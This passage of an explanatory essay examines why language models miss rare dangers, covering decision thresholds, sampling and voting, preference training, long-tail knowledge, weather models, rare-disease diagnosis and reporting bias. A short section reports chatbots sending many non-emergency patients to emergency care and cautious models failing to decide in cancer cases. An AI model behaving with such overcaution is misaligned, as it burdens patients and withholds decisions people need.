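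The probability in the rule should also cover every emergency that a referral would catch. If the man had a 0.4% chance of each of five emergencies, none would reach 1% alone, but his chance of having at least one would be about 2%.

The rule does not depend on which cause is most likely. With two possible answers, picking the likelier one is the same as using a threshold of 50%, which is right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. That threshold also gives the highest accuracy, so a developer who selects a system for its accuracy pushes the system towards it.

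### Picking, sampling and voting

Among 100 patients like this man, a system that always picks the most likely diagnosis would reassure them all, including the three with a torn aorta.

If the system draws one answer at random according to the model's probabilities, it reports a tear 3% of the time. The draw is unrelated to which of the 100 patients have a tear, so each of the three patients who have one gets a warning only 3% of the time. On average, the system still misses 97% of the tears.

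Developers often lower a setting called the temperature to make answers more consistent. The program divides each token's logit by the temperature $T$, which is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that they sum to 1. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities:

$$\frac{0.03^2}{0.03^2 + 0.97^2} = \frac{0.0009}{0.9418} \approx 0.1\%.$$

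This calculation applies if a single token decides between the two answers. In a longer reply, the temperature acts on every token, and its effect depends on where the possible replies diverge.

Another common method draws several answers and keeps the one that appears most often, which helps with mathematics problems that have one correct answer. With five independent draws, the tear wins only if it appears at least three times. There are ten ways to choose which three draws name it, five ways to choose four, and one way to choose all five, so the probability is

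$$10(0.03)^3(0.97)^2 + 5(0.03)^4(0.97) + (0.03)^5 \approx 0.03\%.$$

Taking more draws makes the tear even less likely to win a majority vote, but the draws still contain the information the decision needs. In 100 draws, the tear would appear at least once about 95% of the time, and its share of the draws would estimate its 3% probability. A system could compare that share with the 1% threshold rather than with the one-half mark that a majority vote uses.

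### Replies that cover more than one possibility

These calculations assume that the reply names a single cause. A list can include both the torn aorta and muscle strain. Reading one more line takes the patient little effort, so a danger is worth mentioning at a far lower probability than would justify a hospital visit.

A warning such as "call an ambulance if the pain spreads to your back or you feel faint" is good advice whichever cause the man has. The model's probability of writing that warning is separate from the probability of a torn aorta. If 90% of the replies to such messages in the training text contain a warning, a well-trained model will give warnings a total probability of about 90%, and picking the likeliest reply will probably produce one. The aorta example therefore shows how a chatbot could miss a danger, not that chatbots usually do. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage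 Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) found such conditional advice in the free-text replies of a small open model. The replies sent patients to the emergency room if their blood pressure was above 180/120 and to a clinic if it was lower. A model can't give such advice in a test that accepts only one letter as an answer.

A warning is not always enough, however. Suppose it brings a fraction $w$ of patients with a torn aorta to hospital in time and alarms nobody else. Its expected loss is 2.97 × (1 − $w$), compared with 0.97 for immediate referral, so the warning is better only if it works for more than about two-thirds of those patients. If it works less often, because symptoms change too late or patients ignore the advice, the chatbot should refer the man at once.

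The chatbot could also ask a question or pass the case to a doctor. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) gave clinical models these options and found that the models used them in place of some correct decisions as well as some wrong ones.

### How training on preferences narrows the answers

Developers often train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers. They fit a score, called the reward, to these choices, then train the model to produce high-reward answers while penalizing it for moving away from the base model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people's choices reflect a typicality bias, a preference for familiar and predictable text.

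To test this, *Verbalized Sampling* compared 6,874 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, and raters had judged them equally correct. The answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The reward for an answer $y$ can then be written as its true quality $u(y)$ plus $\alpha \log p_{\text{base}}(y)$, where $\alpha$ measures the bias toward more probable answers. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

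If the penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model, training maximizes the average reward minus this penalty. That quantity equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the trained model and the distribution proportional to $p_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. A KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so the optimum is

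$$p(y) \;\propto\; p_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} \;=\; p_{\text{base}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{u(y)/\beta}.$$

For answers of equal quality, the last factor cancels and the bias acts like a lower temperature. If $\alpha = \beta$, the exponent is 2, so an answer that the base model gave 3% of the time drops to 0.1% even at a temperature setting of 1. The experiment supports the direction of this effect but not its size, because it measured the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. The size also varies with $\beta$, which depends on the developer.

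The proposed remedy, verbalized sampling, is to ask the model for several answers with their probabilities. For poems, the average diversity score was 11.4 when the models wrote one poem at a time, 18.3 when they wrote a list and 21.9 when they also gave probabilities, so about two-thirds of the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities had no clear benefit over asking for all possible answers. A plain list could be enough to make a chatbot mention the torn aorta, but applying the threshold rule also requires its 3% probability.

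Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, later compared the answers a model produces with its description of their probabilities. They told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 trials, but when asked to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. The description was easy because the prompt contained the figures. A test on 100 opinion-survey questions is more informative because the model had to supply the percentages itself. Its direct estimates differed from the real survey results by an average of 22 percentage points (the share of responses that would have to change to match), compared with 46 points when it answered as 100 simulated people.

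Raising the temperature could not fix the first failure. In some of the artificial tasks, the logits of the top two answers differed by more than 14. Turning such a gap into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the maximum setting was 2.

Typicality bias is probably not the only cause. Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every training stage, on five artificial distributions. Its average error rose from 24 points in the base model to 32 after training on example answers, before any training on preferences. It rose to 41 after preference training and 44 after a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on examples can make answers either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

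### When training rewards caution

The quality term $u$ also matters, because a torn aorta and a pulled muscle are not equally good answers to a message about chest pain. Suppose raters prefer a referral to reassurance whatever the patient's risk, and the base model recommends referral as often as the danger occurs. With an exponent of 2, a quality advantage of about $7\beta$ for referral makes the trained model refer the man half the time. An advantage of $14\beta$ makes it refer him almost always, but also 55% of patients whose risk is only 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold. Training on preferences can therefore produce over-referral as well as missed dangers.

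Some chatbots lean towards caution. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, found that GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 94% to 100% of simulated emergencies without special instructions, but sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to the emergency department. The study did not test whether preference training caused this. Cautious models can also fail to decide. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer decisions, models had the relevant knowledge but did not decide in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, and the most cautious models did this most often.

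### Telling a bad choice from missing knowledge

A chatbot that reassures someone with a torn aorta may have failed to recognize the condition, or may have recognized it and reassured them anyway. An experimenter can find out which by changing one thing at a time.

| Experiment | If knowledge is missing | If the choice is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only for the probability of an emergency | Emergencies get about the same probabilities as harmless cases | Emergencies get clearly higher probabilities |
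| Keep the case fixed and say that a miss costs 99 times as much | Any extra referrals include harmless cases as readily as emergencies | Extra referrals go mainly to emergencies |
| Add the relevant medical fact to the prompt | The probabilities improve | Little changes |

Yamin and colleagues ran the first two of these experiments, using the simulated patients from the test of ChatGPT Health and a method from *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026). They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, for a recommendation. They then compared the two sets of answers to find the probability at which each model began to refer patients. A model that begins to refer patients at 20%, for example, acts as if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm.

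The models ranked the cases well, giving a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability of being an emergency than a randomly chosen other case 95% to 99% of the time. Telling GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, that a miss was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral increased the share of emergencies it caught by roughly half, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. This suggests that many of the misses came from how the models used their probabilities to choose an answer. But the probability threshold for calling a case an emergency cannot explain them all, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms. The evidence on ranking is also limited, because the 64 emergencies came from only four written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's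 race and sex.

Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated. A model might rank a case of torn aorta above every harmless case but give it a probability of 0.5% when the correct figure is 3%, so a 1% threshold would miss it. This problem is distinct from missing knowledge or a bad choice, and developers can correct for it by using cases that doctors have reviewed to set the threshold.

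Small models often make choices that contradict their own probabilities. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues gave six small models 200 cases, such as a student who might drop out, and varied only the costs and the wording of the decision (*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, 2026). When the models answered without reasoning first, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Reasoning step by step cut this to between 5% and 8% for three of the models. Mentioning costs also shifted the stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation, although the evidence had not changed. Experimenters should therefore ask for the probability before mentioning costs.

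Researchers can also look for knowledge inside a model by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on its internal numbers. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, found that probes on four open models predicted diabetes about as well as standard statistical methods did. They also told the models the costs of errors, using three wordings. The models' answers responded correctly to both kinds of cost in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording, becoming more cautious when the stated cost of a miss rose and less cautious when the stated cost of a false alarm rose.

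However, a probe can overstate what a model knows. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported that a probe separated dangerous from harmless cases with a ranking score of 98.2%, while the model flagged only 45% of the dangerous cases in its replies. The two figures measure different things, and a better program for reading the replies raised the second to 73%. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 dangerous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages, so the probe may have partly learned to distinguish the writing styles. A fairer test would take both kinds of case from the same source.

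## Experiments on facts and diseases that models have seldom seen

To test directly whether a model misses things because its training text seldom mentioned them, researchers can change the text, retrain the model and compare the results. Retraining is expensive, so most researchers count mentions instead and check whether accuracy rises with the count. Counts alone can mislead, because facts that few people write about may also be harder for other reasons.

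### Counting documents, then deleting them

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For a question about the city of Dante's birth, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The counts are rough. Of the 300 matched documents they read, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

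Accuracy still rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Accuracy depended on how often the two names appeared together. When they shared fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned either name alone did not predict accuracy. If this carries over to medicine, thousands of pages about back pain and thousands about numbness would help a chatbot little unless some of them connected the two symptoms.

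Kandpal and colleagues checked whether obscure questions are simply harder by looking at the answers of people who had the relevant Wikipedia text. These people did best on the questions with the fewest training documents, and so did language models when the prompt included the right paragraph. The models' trouble with obscure questions therefore lay in recalling the facts without the text.

For the retraining test, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of web text. They then deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the collection, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that many documents had originally covered, which is evidence that those documents contributed to the first model's accuracy. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, and the study had no control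 model that lost a random 30% of the text. But the shorter training made the model only slightly worse overall, so it probably explains little of the drop in accuracy.

On questions with few relevant documents, both models did badly. A handful of documents had evidently taught the first model very little.

Adding more web text may not fix this. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to the same trivia facts in five collections and found that the counts correlated at 0.87 to 0.97 between collections. A second collection would therefore mostly repeat what the first already covers well, which fits the slow decline of the missing mass. Larger models did better, but only gradually. Extrapolating from the BLOOM models, the researchers estimated that a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That forecast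 assumed that later models would differ from BLOOM only in size.

### Abbreviations in web pages and hospital notes

Jia and colleagues applied the counting method to medicine by asking models what abbreviations in clinical notes stand for. Across the models they tested, accuracy correlated with the estimated number of training documents that use an abbreviation in the right sense, with coefficients of 0.56 to 0.72. Raw counts gave weaker correlations, 0.44 to 0.66, partly because many abbreviations have several meanings. For example, "CA" can stand for cancer or California.

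Their second test used 100 abbreviations from hospital discharge notes. The correlation between an abbreviation's frequency in the notes and its frequency in the web collection Dolma was only 0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. "AVSS", short for "afebrile, vital signs stable", appears 10,766 times in the notes but in only an estimated 12 Dolma documents. Every model failed on it except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024.

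Newer models did much better than their size alone would suggest. On the first test, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 64%, the same as the original LLaMA with 65 billion. On the second, the same LLaMA model scored 71%, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters scored 83%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96%. The training text of the newer models is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the abbreviations appeared in it more often or the models learned more from each appearance.

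Comparing Me-LLaMA with the model it was built from comes closer to an experiment on exposure. Its developers continued training a 13-billion-parameter model on text that included hospital notes. Me-LLaMA scored 84% on the discharge-note abbreviations, compared with 61% for the original model, and did particularly well on abbreviations that are common in notes but rare online. However, the training notes came from the same hospital database that Jia and colleagues used to build the test. Extra medical training did not always help. Neither of the two sizes of OpenBioLLM scored higher than the Llama 3 model it was built on.

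Jia and colleagues tested models on twelve disputed medical claims and found that the share of documents supporting a claim predicted the models' answers better than the number of supporting documents did. Among the Dolma documents that took a side, 66% supported magnet therapy for arthritis, and none of three models with known training text rejected the claim. Twelve claims are too few to be conclusive, but the finding suggests that a model could give a reassuring answer even when many pages carry a warning, if more pages offer reassurance.

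### Obscure courts

Court cases can be ranked from famous to obscure. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested models on random cases from the three levels of the American federal courts, using questions with checkable answers, such as who wrote the opinion and whether the court upheld the earlier decision. GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. Errors were least common for the Supreme Court, more common for the appeals courts and most common for the district courts, where most cases begin. Among Supreme Court cases, the error rates of three of the four models fell sharply for roughly the most prominent tenth, judged by their place in the citation network.

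Dahl and colleagues did not count training documents, and prominence among lawyers is an imperfect substitute for that count. The models did worst on cases from the appeals court for the District of Columbia, which lawyers generally consider the most influential one. They also did poorly on the Supreme Court's newest and oldest cases.

When asked who wrote an opinion, the models named a few justices far too often. Llama 2 favoured Justice Story, who wrote the famous *Amistad* opinion, and PaLM 2 favoured Justice McLean, who is better known for his dissents. Critics of language models describe this kind of failure, in which a familiar answer replaces an obscure one, although McLean is not an obviously familiar answer. The researchers always took each model's most likely answer, which would exaggerate even a slight preference for one justice.

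All four models were overconfident, and their calibration was worse for the lower courts. A person without a lawyer, whose case is probably in a district court, would therefore get more false answers and less warning about them. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the error rates are out of date. Overall improvements in accuracy since then do not show whether the gap between famous and obscure cases has narrowed.

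### When the right answer is improbable text

An answer can also be rare as a string of words. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that training on next-token prediction would make models sensitive to an answer's probability even when a fixed rule determines the answer. A shift cipher is a good test because it moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, so the same rule decodes both ordinary and strange sentences. As predicted, the models of the time did better when the decoded message was probable text.

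OpenAI then trained a model called o1 to reason through problems step by step. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that an early version of o1 decoded 92% of the most probable messages but 47% of the least probable ones. The model also tended to use more tokens before answering when the answer was improbable.

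Uncommon tasks were much less difficult for o1 than for earlier models. Earlier models were good at forming acronyms from the first letters of words but much worse at using the second letters, while o1 scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the uncommon one. Differences are hard to detect when scores are this high, so McCoy and colleagues made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Training for reasoning had reduced the effect of rarity without removing it. The model is now two years old, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

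The cipher results resemble the mistake of ignoring strong evidence because the base rate is low. The coded letters determine the message completely, so someone who decoded them perfectly could ignore how unusual it was. But a model that sometimes makes decoding errors is more accurate on average if it favours probable words, and it does worst when the message is improbable. This could affect a diagnosis with an unfamiliar name. It is less likely to affect advice such as "go to hospital today", which is ordinary text however rare the disease.

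### A weather model without the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran a retraining experiment with the control that Kandpal and colleagues lacked. Their weather model, FourCastNet, uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state a few hours later. Like a language model, it learns by predicting what comes next in a long record of mostly ordinary events. The researchers were able to train it 25 times.

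Researchers took a training record for weather models and removed every moment when a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 to 5 was present anywhere in the world, about a quarter of the record. For the control, they removed a random quarter but kept those cyclones. They trained five models on each version, starting from different random settings, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from later years. Both versions lost the same amount of data, so a consistent difference between the two groups of models must come from the missing storms.

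Hurricane Lee reached Category 5 in 2023, which in these data means that the air pressure at its centre fell below 970 hectopascals (the lower the pressure, the stronger the storm). Nearly all forecasts from the control models, and from models trained on the full record, predicted a pressure below 970. Every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones stayed above 980, which corresponds to a moderate Category 3 storm. When the forecasts for the 20 cyclones started after the storms had grown stronger than anything in the reduced record, these models predicted that the storms would weaken. Yet they forecast ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones about as well as the other models did, so an average score would not have revealed the problem.

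Sun and colleagues also removed strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. The models still predicted that storms there would intensify, though less accurately than models trained on the full record, so they could apply what they had learned in one ocean to another. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure remained in all the training sets but did not help, probably because they form by a different physical process. By analogy, a language model might recognize a rare nerve emergency from what it has learned about other compressed nerves, but gain little from diseases that only share a symptom with that emergency.

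The experiment establishes a cause because the researchers themselves changed the models' exposure to strong tropical cyclones and kept the quantity of data the same. Its main limitation is that the models' training data contained no such cyclones, whereas most medical emergencies appear somewhere in a language model's training text. Unlike a weather model, a language model can also read a description of an event it has seen no examples of.

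Later studies broadly agree that weather models handle unprecedented extremes less well than ordinary weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested several AI models on heat, cold and wind records. Most of the AI models beat the European weather centre's leading physics-based model in ordinary conditions, but the physics-based model was better on record-breaking events at nearly all forecast ranges. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far an event exceeded the record.

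Testing only on events that happened rewards a model that forecasts too many records. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast exceeded the record, and got the same result. Similarly, a medical test made up only of emergencies would favour an over-cautious chatbot.

Extremes that are new to a region may be easier to predict if similar ones have occurred elsewhere. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines this possibility for the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024, which at least one AI model predicted well.

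Newer weather models forecast cyclones much better than earlier ones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. The best, FGN, beat the European centre's physics-based system at locating about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but still tended to underestimate peak winds. Rarity may not be the only reason, because the paper notes that the reconstruction of past weather used to train these models also understates the strongest winds in cyclones. A model that learned it perfectly would therefore understate them too.

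Better records of extremes may be part of the solution. The developers of WeatherNext Cyclones added a worldwide database of historical cyclones to the training data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that, for storms from 2023 to 2025, the model's forecasts of path, intensity and size had an advantage of a day or more over those of leading operational models, meaning that its four-day forecast was about as good as their three-day forecast. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the database.

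### Rare diseases in 2,000 patient records

Jiang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how language models diagnose rare diseases. They randomly sampled 2,000 records from a collection of 10,374 real patients with confirmed genetic diagnoses. Each model received a list of the patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature, and returned up to five ranked diagnoses. The main measure was Recall@1, the share of cases in which the first diagnosis was correct.

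The researchers called a disease ultra-rare if it affects fewer than 1 person in 100,000, and less rare otherwise. Most doctors seldom see even the less rare diseases.

| System | Recall@1, less rare | Recall@1, ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models | 7.2–40.6% | 0.7–4.6% |
| Five models specialized in medicine | 35.6–46.9% | 3.6–7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
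| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Retrieval tool | 31.4% | 25.6% |

Most of the small models scored close to 40% on the less rare diseases, but all scored 4.6% or less on the ultra-rare ones. Scores also fell when the diseases were divided into finer groups by rarity. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, one of the small models, was right in 45.8% of cases when a disease affected 1 to 9 people in 100,000, 18.2% when it affected 1 to 9 in a million, and 0.4% when it was rarer.

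DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, did far better than the small models, which have at most 32 billion. Reasoning seems to add less than the table suggests, because with reasoning on, the model returned no usable answer for 90 of the 939 ultra-rare cases, and those 90 were harder than average. On the cases that both versions answered, reasoning added 1.9 percentage points. Training on medical text did not reliably help. OpenBioLLM-8B scored a point lower on the ultra-rare diseases than a general model of the same size and family.

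The retrieval tool, which is not a language model, compares the patient's findings with expert-written profiles of 8,553 diseases and gives more weight to unusual findings. Its score of 25.6% suggests that the findings often contain enough information to identify an ultra-rare disease. But the patient records and the profiles often draw on the same publications, so the tool sometimes matches a patient with a profile based partly on that patient. The tool scored 49.4% before the researchers dropped findings that only the patient's own publication supported.

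Even that correction may be too weak, because one curator's account created 98.7% of the records and the same curator wrote many of the profile entries. A stricter control, which dropped every finding that the patient's own publication supported, cut the score to 5.2%. That control is almost certainly too strict, because it also drops findings that other publications confirm. On 243 ultra-rare cases from three independent collections, the tool scored 23.0% overall, but its scores on the individual collections ranged from 0% to 53.8%. Its advantage over the small models is therefore plausible, but its small lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro could easily disappear. The language models may also have an unmeasured advantage, because the original case reports could have been in their training data.

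### A ceiling on selective answering

A model with low accuracy might still be useful if it answered only when confident and left other cases to a doctor. Jiang and colleagues use a simple counting argument to show when this cannot work.

Suppose a model's first diagnosis is right in a fraction $p$ of $N$ cases, and the system passes on only a fraction $c$ of its answers. There are $pN$ correct diagnoses in total. The system passes on $cN$ answers, and the number of correct ones among them can't exceed either $pN$ or $cN$. Dividing by $cN$ gives

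$$\text{accuracy of the answers passed on} \;\le\; \frac{\min(pN,\, cN)}{cN} = \min\left(1, \frac{p}{c}\right).$$

The best of the small models has $p = 4.6\%$, meaning it correctly diagnoses 46 of 1,000 patients with ultra-rare diseases. If the system forwards only 100 of these 1,000 answers, at most 46% of those forwarded can be correct, so at least 54 must be wrong.

More generally, a system that answers a fraction $c$ of cases and must be right in at least a fraction $\tau$ of those answers needs a Recall@1 $p \ge \tau c$. To reach 50% accuracy on a tenth of cases, a model needs a Recall@1 of at least 5%, and none of the eight small models has that. Better confidence scores would not help. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gave its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones about 90% of the time, but the highest accuracy it could have reached on a tenth of cases was 43%.

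All three DeepSeek configurations pass this test because their Recall@1 exceeds 10%, which raises the ceiling to 100%, though passing doesn't guarantee good results. With the strictest control for shared publications, the retrieval tool's Recall@1 of 5.2% allowed up to 52% accuracy on the most confident tenth of cases, but the tool achieved only 12.3%.

The ceiling also depends on what counts as a correct answer. If a doctor will consider all five diagnoses on the list, $p$ becomes the share of cases in which one of them is right. The 50% target is then unreachable for only four of the eight small models.

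A patient with a rare disease may at first need only a referral to the right specialist, rather than a diagnosis. *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 14 models chose among 30 specialties for such patients. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 chose an acceptable specialty about 70% of the time. On 78 cases from published reports, the models averaged 60%, compared with 49% for three nurses and 46% for three people without medical training. The task was easier than naming a disease because several specialties could count as correct, and the study did not measure how often the training text mentioned each disease. Still, the results suggest that a model can often choose a suitable specialty without identifying the disease.

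### Why prevalence and exposure remain entangled

Much of the fall from about 40% to less than 5% comes from how the results are averaged, so it is less direct evidence than it appears that small models fail on rare diseases. In the full collection, the less rare group covers only 81 diseases, and the five most common account for 59.6% of its cases. Neurofibromatosis type 1, a well-known condition that causes tumours on nerves, alone accounts for 34.7%.

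Suppose a model always recognizes neurofibromatosis and gets 10% of cases right for each of the other 80 diseases (invented figures). Averaged over cases, its score is

$$0.347 \times 100\% + 0.653 \times 10\% \approx 41\%.$$

If every disease counts equally, its score is

$$\frac{1 \times 100\% + 80 \times 10\%}{81} \approx 11\%.$$

The real results follow a similar pattern. When Jiang and colleagues gave equal weight to each disease instead of each case, the small models' score on the less rare group fell from about 40% to about 10%. Their scores on the ultra-rare group hardly changed, because no single disease dominates it. The small models' scores on the less rare group had been roughly 9 to 25 times as high as on the ultra-rare group, but were now only 2 to 6 times as high. The retrieval tool went from scoring slightly better on the less rare diseases to scoring better on the ultra-rare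 ones.

Averaging over cases measures how well a model does on patients like those in the collection. These differ from the patients a clinic sees, because doctors tend to publish cases that interest them. Averaging over diseases measures how broad a model's knowledge is. Neither average is right for every purpose, but by both, the small models rarely identified the ultra-rare diseases.

One possible cause of the remaining gap is that diseases that affect more people usually attract more articles, patient groups and web pages, so a model's training data contains more about them. Another is that they may have more typical or distinctive symptoms. Jiang and colleagues found that the gap per disease largely remained when they compared diseases with equal numbers of cases. It also remained when they paired less rare diseases with ultra-rare ones that had similar numbers of cases, but they found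 only 13 such pairs. The number of cases is only a rough guide to how much training text discusses a disease, since two diseases with ten cases each could differ a hundredfold in the number of web pages about them.

The retrieval tool can look up a profile of every disease, while a language model must rely on what it learned in training. A model that had never learned a disease's profile would fail even if it read the patient's findings perfectly. So the tool's success also doesn't establish that language models fail to use evidence in the prompt, though Jiang and colleagues take it as a sign that they do.

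Kandpal and colleagues' deletion experiments and the results on abbreviations make it plausible that exposure explains much of the gap, but neither study tested diagnosis. A direct test would add articles about a random half of the ultra-rare diseases to a model's training text. If exposure is the cause, the model should improve mainly on that half, even though the diseases in both halves are equally rare in the population.

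## Experiments on how models estimate probabilities

A model that has learned about a rare event can still get its probability wrong. Next-token prediction pushes a model towards the frequencies in its training text. If people write about disasters disproportionately often, a model that matched its text perfectly would overestimate their probability. Critics expect the opposite error, an estimate that is too low.

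### How text distorts frequencies

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, compared word and phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text with facts about the world. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, compared with 0.7 million for "breathed". "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". Crash mentions can be compared more closely with actual events because official crash figures exist.

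| Vehicle | Crashes in the US, 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The mentions can refer to any country and any year, so the figures in the last column mean little on their own. But relative to how often each happens, plane crashes get about 18,000 times as many mentions as car crashes.

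Gordon and Van Durme attribute reporting bias to people leaving out what their readers already know and writing about what interests them. Writing about what is interesting can also leave out rare events, because people seldom mention an unusual fact that seems trivial, such as a scratch on the left arm.

The effect on a perfectly trained model is easy to calculate. Suppose writers are $r$ times as likely to describe an emergency as a harmless case with the same symptoms. Then

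$$\text{odds in the text} = r \times \text{true odds}.$$

If the true odds are 1 to 999 and $r$ is 50, the odds in the text are 50 to 999, which is a probability of 4.8%. The model would overestimate the danger nearly fiftyfold.

But $r$ can differ between symptoms. Accounts of cauda equina syndrome probably emphasize numbness and lost bladder control and omit the weeks of ordinary backache that came first, so $r$ could be below 1 for a message that mentions only backache. The same training text could lead a model to overestimate the probability of the emergency when the symptoms are dramatic and underestimate it when they are mild. This is a conjecture, since Gordon and Van Durme counted words and phrases, not symptoms.

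### What models learn from distorted text

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, had the early models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 complete phrases such as "The person is". They then compared each verb's score with how often people do that thing in a lifetime. The scores were further from the real frequencies than simple word counts were (a KL divergence of 3.08 to 3.77, against 2.94), mostly because the models overestimated very rare actions. For some events, such as dying, the scores were even higher than the frequency in text. BERT's highest-scoring verb after "The person is" was "killed", at 7.5%.

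A fair objection is that hardly anyone writes "The person is breathing", so a model that predicts text well should give "breathing" a low score. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that these scores are not frequencies, though researchers often use them as a proxy for plausibility. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that models of the time also amplified reporting bias about the colours of objects, by 5% to 6% on average.

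Larger models overcame some of this reporting bias. In Google's collection of books, "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana", because writers rarely need to say that bananas are yellow. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models on the typical colours of 521 objects. Choosing colours by word counts gave the right answer for 36% of the objects, and the older models did about as well. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, reached 65% when given five examples. For objects with a single usual colour, the largest GPT-3 model scored 82%, compared with 44% for word counts.

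The counts covered only neighbouring words, so the large models may have learned the colours from longer passages. A model can also score well on the test by identifying yellow as the most common colour for bananas, even if its estimate of the share that are green is wrong. Its estimate of the probability of a rare emergency could be wrong in the same way.

*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing rare events by comparing the probabilities that models gave to pairs of sentences. On average, five models gave a higher probability to a possible event than to an impossible one ("The teacher bought the laptop" versus "The laptop bought the teacher") in 96% of pairs. They gave a higher probability to a likely event than to an unlikely one ("The nanny tutored the boy" versus "The boy tutored the nanny") in only 78% of pairs, whereas people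 preferred the likely event in 95%. Larger models did better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but the largest, with 30 billion parameters, reached only 84%.

Kauf and colleagues suggest that reporting bias explains this pattern, because texts almost never describe laptops buying teachers but often describe surprising events. They did not test this explanation by changing the training text. They also found that a sentence's probability depended heavily on its individual words. Swapping the nanny and the boy changed the sentence's meaning but often barely changed its probability, so a sentence's probability is a poor measure of how likely the event is.

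### GPT-4 and 553 clinicians

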